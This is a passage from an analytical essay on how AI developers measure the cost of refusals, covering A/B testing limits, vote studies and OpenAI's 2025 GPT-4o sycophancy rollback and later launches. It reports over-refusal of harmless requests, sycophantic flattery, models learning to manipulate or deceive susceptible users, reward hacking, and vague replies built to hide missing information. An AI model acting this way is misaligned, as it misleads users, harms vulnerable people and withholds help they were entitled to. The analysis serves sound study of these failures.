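Old habits can instead make the test underestimate the benefit of a new classifier. A biologist who gave up asking Fable 5 about proteins won't discover that the new classifier allows the question. Counterfactual logging can't find this person because they never send the request. The team could analyze new users separately, since they haven't yet learned what to avoid.

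### Averages that hide small groups

The effect of a refusal varies between groups. Kireyev estimated that a refusal from GPT-4o lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in a general sample of WildChat, but by only 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its riskier prompts. The model was the same in both, so the difference probably comes from who was using it and what they wanted.

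Even a well-designed A/B test can be too small to show how refusals affect the users they could harm most. If 30 of the 1,500 affected users in each arm were asking about an overdose, the team could not reliably detect even a 25-percentage-point difference in their return rate. Return rate would also be a poor measure of the harm to these users.

Capping extreme values, a standard technique, would make this worse. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend it because one business that buys thousands of items can distort a shop's average. But refusal cost may consist largely of extreme values. In the earlier painkiller example, capping each loss at two hours would remove almost all of the total, because nearly all of it came from one person's stay in hospital. A team studying refusals should review such cases individually.

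### Bundled changes and misleading engagement

Companies often test a new model that combines several changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one example, a version of GPT-4o tested in April 2025. If a new model refuses less, answers faster and remembers more about the user, the company can't tell which of these changes caused an increase in return visits.

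To separate the effects of two changes, the developer would need four arms: neither change, fewer refusals only, better memory only, and both. This would also show whether the changes interact. For example, fewer refusals might be harmless alone but risky in a model that remembers a user's delusions and builds on them.

Engagement can also rise because a product has got worse. In Kohavi and Longbotham's example, worse search results make people search more often in the short term. They prefer to measure sessions per user, because people who find what they need tend to come back.

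Refusals can inflate message counts in the same way. In the GPT-3.5 logs where users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, Kireyev found that 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and it often then produced what it had refused. A developer counting messages would have recorded these users as more engaged. A user who gets a complete answer straight away may have no reason to send another message.

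Return visits are a better measure, but people also return to a model that flatters them. Judging a test by ratings and return visits could therefore make a justified refusal look like a fault.

### How refusals fare in side-by-side votes

Researchers have also used votes to compare refusals with answers. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people enter a prompt, read replies from two models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier separated ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as saying that the model has no access to today's gold price.

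| Type of reply | Replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of their contests with ordinary answers. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27%, so voters objected much less to a warning than to an outright refusal.

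Weaker models refusing more often can't explain the result. After adjusting for the models involved, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal lowered it by 21.

These votes don't separate wrongful refusals from rightful ones. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, and many of the unflagged prompts concerned things like jokes or cheating in video games. But a prompt can break a company's policy without being flagged. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest. If voters were mainly punishing wrongful refusals, the gap should be much larger.

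Votes may still help predict how much business a developer loses by refusing. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same site (now called LMArena) to model which systems people would choose for safe and risky prompts. It concludes that stricter moderation by proprietary models lets lower-quality open models compete for the risky prompts. This is a prediction from a model of people's choices, and the votes don't record customers switching.

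### How the style of a refusal changes reactions

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 participants each rated eight replies, for 3,840 ratings. They chose topics from a list and saw a prewritten question with an invented motive for asking it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Participants then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on several seven-point scales.

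The average ratings, calculated from the paper's regression results, were:

| Style of reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Vague, partial answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

The researchers recommend partial answers, which lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 for a flat refusal. But they had told GPT-4o to make these answers seem cooperative while keeping them vague, and not to admit that anything was missing. Participants didn't have to use the information, so they had little chance to discover that it was useless. A science teacher planning a lesson would find out when the experiment didn't work. Partial answers may therefore have been rated higher partly because participants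 hadn't noticed what they had lost.

In real conversations with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev found that short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. Pasch also found that longer ethical refusals won more votes. It isn't clear that length itself helps, because a long refusal often contains an explanation or useful information.

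*Let Them Down Easy!* also allows a rough comparison of wrongful and rightful refusals. Adding up its regression coefficients gives an average satisfaction with flat refusals of about 1.7 for participants given harmless motives and 2.4 for those given harmful ones. Both groups disliked being refused, but those with harmless motives disliked it more. The paper reports the opposite, that participants with harmful motives reacted more negatively. However, its regression includes a variable that the motive and the style of reply already determine, so the coefficients can't be interpreted one at a time.

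### Whether votes measure the cost

The people in these studies had little or nothing to lose from a refusal. When one model in Chatbot Arena refuses, the other often answers, so the voter still gets the information. The participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* were playing a role and didn't need an answer.

Their votes can therefore show which reply people prefer, but not how much someone who needed help lost because of a refusal. Counting votes also gives every refusal the same weight. In the earlier example of limericks and painkillers, 99.8% of the votes would concern limericks, although the painkiller questions accounted for most of the time lost.

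The same limit applies to the closest comparison a developer has published. OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and the other to give whatever help it safely could. Outside reviewers compared the two versions' replies to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT about topics related to illicit behaviour. They found the second version more helpful in 53% of cases, found the refusing version more helpful in 30%, and tied the two in the rest. They rated 90% of the second version's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusing version's.

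Because only the safety training changed, this experiment isolates its effect much better than comparing two commercial models would. OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5 and found a similar gap in helpfulness (56% to 32%), but those models differ in many other ways. In both comparisons, the judges were reviewers who saw both replies and didn't need either for their own work. The study doesn't show whether the people who originally sent the prompts finished their work, went elsewhere or came back.

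No developer appears to have published an A/B test that changed refusals for live users and measured what those users did next, though companies may have run such tests privately. In November 2026, Kireyev said the effect of refusals on users had still not been measured on any production model.

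## What OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy postmortem shows about launch decisions

No developer has published a live experiment on refusals, but OpenAI has described how it used production data to approve a launch it came to regret. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly because users in a small A/B test had liked it. The update was sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's postmortem of 2 May 2025 doesn't discuss refusals, but the weight OpenAI gave to ratings and usage data is relevant because developers also look for the cost of refusals in such data.

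### The update and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The New York Times reported that one user jokingly pitched a cafe serving soggy cereal, and the model told them the idea had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

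OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

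The previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Staff called it GG and the withdrawn model HH. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI still restored GG, because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

An A/B test usually compares a new version with the current one, so it can miss a fault that grows a little with each update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. If each had raised the share of flattering replies by four percentage points, every test would have shown only a small change, but the total rise would have been 20 points. Wrongful refusals could increase in the same way. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older one.

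### What could stop a launch

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them into one model, which it evaluates before launch. The postmortem describes four main kinds of evaluation:

| Evaluation | What OpenAI looked at | Could it block a launch? | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Apparently not | Generally good |
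| Spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff | Apparently not | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | No sign of a failure |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Apparently not | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also had tests for hallucination and deception, but mostly used them to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not part of the launch process.

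Safety tests built around malicious users tend to miss both sycophancy and wrongful refusals, because the people harmed are usually ordinary users.

### One kind of data, three uses

After its initial training, a model like GPT-4o goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers to prompts, the developer scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several signals, based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec, and whether users like them.

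The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI is cautious about the exact cause, but believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then used thumbs ratings again, as one of the measures in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tried those on users before launch. One version, HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day. User approval therefore helped OpenAI train the model, choose it over the alternatives and justify releasing it.

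The A/B test did measure something real. Its ratings were new, so it showed that people using the updated model approved of it. It could not show why they approved. Suppose that users like 80% of helpful replies and 40% of unhelpful ones, and that flattery raises those figures to 90% and 60%. Three models might then compare like this:

| Model | Helpful replies | Flattering replies | Replies that users like |
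|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80% | 10% | 73% |
| More helpful model | 85% | 10% | 75% |
| More flattering model | 75% | 80% | 80% |

Training these models on approval makes the last row much more likely, because flattery is an easy way to earn a high score. The least helpful model then scores highest in the A/B test. Without that training, flattery would probably change little between versions, and a rise in approval would be decent evidence of a more helpful model. A measure not used in training, such as expert judgments of whether each reply solved the user's problem, would rank the three models correctly.

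Something similar seems to have happened with earlier versions of GPT-4o. In a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, people who worked on the model described training it heavily on user preferences. These came from pairs of replies that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Pre-release versions improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected in LMArena's public votes. Engineers kept using these signals for later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

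Two of the three A/B measures that OpenAI names, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, had also served as training signals. The third, usage, was not independent of training in practice either. One person who worked on the model told the Journal that training on user signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily users.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that models trained on ratings from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them for better ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else. The average result of an A/B test would barely reflect this. Extra safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but made the manipulation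 subtler in others.

Meta later tried this kind of training with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would get a "love" reaction, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose by 28% in live A/B tests, which means people reacted more warmly, but not necessarily that the answers improved. The researchers also ran into reward hacking, where a model raises its score without giving better answers, and concluded that the love reward needs careful balancing against the other two.

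### The wrong call

OpenAI's test results for the update were good, but some of its own staff were uneasy about it. The postmortem describes the decision as whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to the postmortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the people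 who decided to launch HH knew about the discussion, they had a fairly precise description of the fault.

Two things could explain why users in the test liked a model that the public ridiculed. The people who complained after the launch were ChatGPT's most vocal users and may not have been typical, so average approval could have stayed high throughout. OpenAI hasn't published the ratings from those few days. Flattery is also harder to spot in private. Someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it until they see a stranger's screenshot of the model giving the same praise to an obviously bad idea.

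In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might have helped, but HH had also done well on daily return, which already covers more than a single reply. Longer-term usage can also mislead. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study with 981 people and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use chatbots more. Either way, a company that treated frequent return as proof of benefit would have counted these users as successes.

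The harm was also hard to see in OpenAI's production data because the company wasn't looking for it. Its investigators searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In the postmortem, OpenAI committed to six changes:

- Approve the model's behaviour explicitly at each launch, and treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block it.
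- Sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback before launch.
- Give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
- Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests.
- Test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

OpenAI's most important commitment was to block launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped HH from launching.

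The postmortem doesn't specify how many testers must object to block a launch, how serious their objections must be, or who decides. If a later launch goes ahead, outsiders can't tell whether the testers were satisfied or the company overruled them again. People who volunteer to give feedback in the alpha phase are also probably no more typical of users than people who press thumbs-down.

### Too much weight, or too few measures

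One lesson commentators drew was that OpenAI had given user approval too much weight. Willison (2025) thought its biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the spot checks. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and argued that any use of thumbs-up data in training is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's own teams similarly found that the training had relied too heavily on exchanges that users liked.

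OpenAI also had no specific measure of sycophancy to compare with the approval data. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, emphasised that it had run no evaluations for sycophancy. Such a test was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's main conclusion was that it urgently needed these tests.

The two lessons lead to different remedies. If the missing test was the main problem, OpenAI could keep training on ratings as long as it also measured sycophancy. Suppose a test had shown that HH was sycophantic in 15% of its replies and GG in 5%. The launch team could have weighed that difference against the rise in daily return, and would probably have held the update back.

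But that test would have protected users only from sycophancy. If the next update sounded more certain than it should, and users liked that too, a team with no measure of overconfidence would again have to weigh good A/B results against the unease of a few testers. Giving user approval less weight offers some protection against faults that nobody has thought to measure.

The evidence from the April launch points slightly more towards OpenAI giving too much weight to user approval than towards its lack of a sycophancy score. Its testers had noticed that something was off, and OpenAI launched anyway because users approved. A score would have made the testers' warning harder to dismiss, but OpenAI could also have delayed the launch for a few days and had people read a sample of replies.

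### What this means for refusals

The postmortem doesn't mention any measure of wrongful refusals. OpenAI may have had one, but nothing in its account suggests that a rise in wrongful refusals could have blocked a launch. The safety tests that could block a launch probably wouldn't catch such a rise, because a model that refuses more gives malicious users less help. Wrongful refusals could count against an update mainly by lowering its scores for general usefulness, bothering the expert testers or making users less satisfied. OpenAI based its April 2025 launch decision on user satisfaction, which flattery also raises.

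Flattery can hide the effect of refusals because it affects far more conversations. In the earlier example of an A/B test, refusals affected 2% of users and lowered the overall return rate by 0.1 percentage points, which would take about 3.8 million users in each arm to detect. If flattery raised everyone's return rate from 60% to 61%, the team could detect the change with about 38,000 users in each arm. If one update added that flattery and also doubled the number of people refused, the return rate would still rise by 0.9 points, so the team would see a clear success and launch the update.

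User approval also rises when a developer removes refusals that were right, since people dislike those too. The safety tests might stop such an update, but only if they covered the kind of request it newly allowed.

Companies should still consider user approval, because ratings and complaints are among the few signs that a model is refusing too much. If OpenAI gives them less weight and puts nothing in their place, it will be less likely to launch a sycophantic model but more likely to overlook wrongful refusals. Its new grounds for blocking a launch don't clearly fill this gap, because they don't mention refusals. A preachy model might count as having a bad personality, and an erratic one as unreliable, but a model could refuse many harmless requests calmly, honestly and consistently without failing on any of the listed grounds.

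So for refusals, the lack of a specific measure is the more serious problem. Counting wrongful refusals in labelled samples would let a launch team see an increase without relying on user approval. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it knew that its classifiers would flag many harmless requests and accepted that. The April postmortem suggests that OpenAI, by contrast, decided to launch its update without knowing what it was giving up for higher user approval.

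### Sycophancy in later system cards

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy tests part of its launch process, and its next major launch included one. The system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model, where lower is better. Early A/B tests on live traffic also showed a large drop in sycophancy.

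However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, which could recreate the original problem with a different metric. If the same grader produced both the training rewards and the test scores, the model may have learned to score well with that grader, perhaps by dropping obvious praise while still agreeing with bad plans. OpenAI didn't state in the card whether the graders were the same. The live traffic measurements show that the improvement carried over to real conversations, but not that the grader detects subtle flattery. People could check this by labelling a sample of the replies that the grader passed.

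OpenAI's later system cards put more emphasis on related risks. The *GPT-5.1 System Card*, from November 2025, describes mental health and emotional reliance as part of the standard safety tests before launch. The cards for GPT-5.3 Instant, in March 2026, and for an update to GPT-5.6, in August 2026, report scores for both, but their safety sections have no score for sycophancy or wrongful refusals. A model can be sycophantic without causing emotional reliance, for example by praising a bad business plan.

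OpenAI promised to run sycophancy tests but didn't promise to publish the results, so their absence from the cards doesn't prove that it stopped testing. Without those results, outsiders can't compare these launches with GPT-5. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra did cover refusals, in a chart of safety against helpfulness on legitimate requests. But the chart came from an offline evaluation, which the card doesn't describe as able to block a launch.

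### Two launches with worse self-harm scores

GPT-5.3 Instant is a useful case because OpenAI wanted it to refuse less and published safety scores that got worse in some areas. Here are the scores on the Production Benchmarks, where higher is safer:

| Type of content | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
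| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.2% | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm | 87.4% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Sexual content | 93.0% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Graphic violence | 88.9% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Hate | 95.9% | 85.1% | 86.8% |
| Extremism | 100% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Biology | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model's replies broke the policy more often than GPT-5.2 Instant's for sexual content (13.4%, up from 7.4%) and self-harm (10.5%, up from 7.7%), but less often for non-violent illicit behaviour (7.9%, down from 16.8%). OpenAI says the declines for graphic violence and violent illicit behaviour have low statistical significance.

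The card describes the model as better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant but worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. Its simple average across the eight scores is 90.5%, slightly below both GPT-5.1 Instant (90.9%) and GPT-5.2 Instant (91.6%), so OpenAI presumably gave some categories more weight than others.

On HealthBench, a separate test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 10.1 percentage points lower than its predecessor at handling possible emergencies, especially at judging when to ask for more information before sending someone to get care. It scored 4.4 points higher at asking for important missing information in general. The card doesn't link either change to the effort to cut refusals and caveats. Still, someone who has taken too many painkillers could be harmed more by a mistake about urgency than by a preachy warning, and a count of refusals wouldn't include that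 mistake.

OpenAI launched the model anyway. It relied on extra safeguards in ChatGPT to limit sexual content, and cited the live tests that had found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm.

Five months later, simulated and live tests disagreed again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the new default model for paying users, did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in simulated conversations, while live tests showed no increase in undesirable replies. OpenAI again promised to investigate the disagreement, but the card doesn't mention what the first investigation found.

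In both cases, OpenAI launched despite worse offline results and cited better results from live use. These launches only partly resemble the one in April 2025. OpenAI was now checking live replies for harm rather than for whether users liked them, which is a much more relevant measure. It also disclosed the decline at launch. The offline tests are deliberately difficult, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that more people will get a bad reply.

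But a live test can easily miss a change in something rare. Suppose each arm of an A/B test has a million conversations, of which 500 concern self-harm. The old model gives an undesirable reply in 25 of them and the new one in 35, a rise of 40%. The test would have only about a 27% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Neither card reports how many such conversations OpenAI reviewed, so "did not observe an increase" could rest on good evidence of safety or on very little evidence either way. A live test that found no increase in wrongful refusals about overdoses would call for the same caution.

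### The return of user signals

OpenAI remained under pressure to please users. Many people found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to the older model again. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

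In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google in a memo that asked staff for "better use of user signals" and gave topping LMArena as an example of the aim. According to the Journal report in Low, he believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. OpenAI may be able to use the same data more carefully, but the memo made a high ranking in public votes an explicit goal, and GPT-4o had done well in such votes before its sycophancy became a scandal.

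Altman's memo also asked for ChatGPT to answer a wider range of questions, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. That could have included refusing less, although the article doesn't mention refusals. GPT-5.2 was due out the week after the memo, and executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve it. GPT-5.2 Instant then drew complaints about needless refusals and preachiness, which OpenAI tried to fix with GPT-5.3 Instant.

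So even a company that was trying hard to increase daily use released a model that refused too much. OpenAI hasn't published the A/B results for GPT-5.2 Instant. The refusals may have been too rare to affect those results, or OpenAI may have seen the problem and decided the model's other improvements outweighed it.

Lawsuits and regulators may reveal more about how OpenAI makes these choices. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on subjects including sycophancy, child safety and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Families have also sued over suicides and delusions that they blame on ChatGPT. Harm from a wrongful refusal would be much harder to prove than harm from a sycophantic answer, because the transcript would contain no harmful answer to point to, only a record of the help the user didn't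 get. Legal pressure is therefore likely to make companies more careful about flattery and dangerous advice than about refusing harmless requests.
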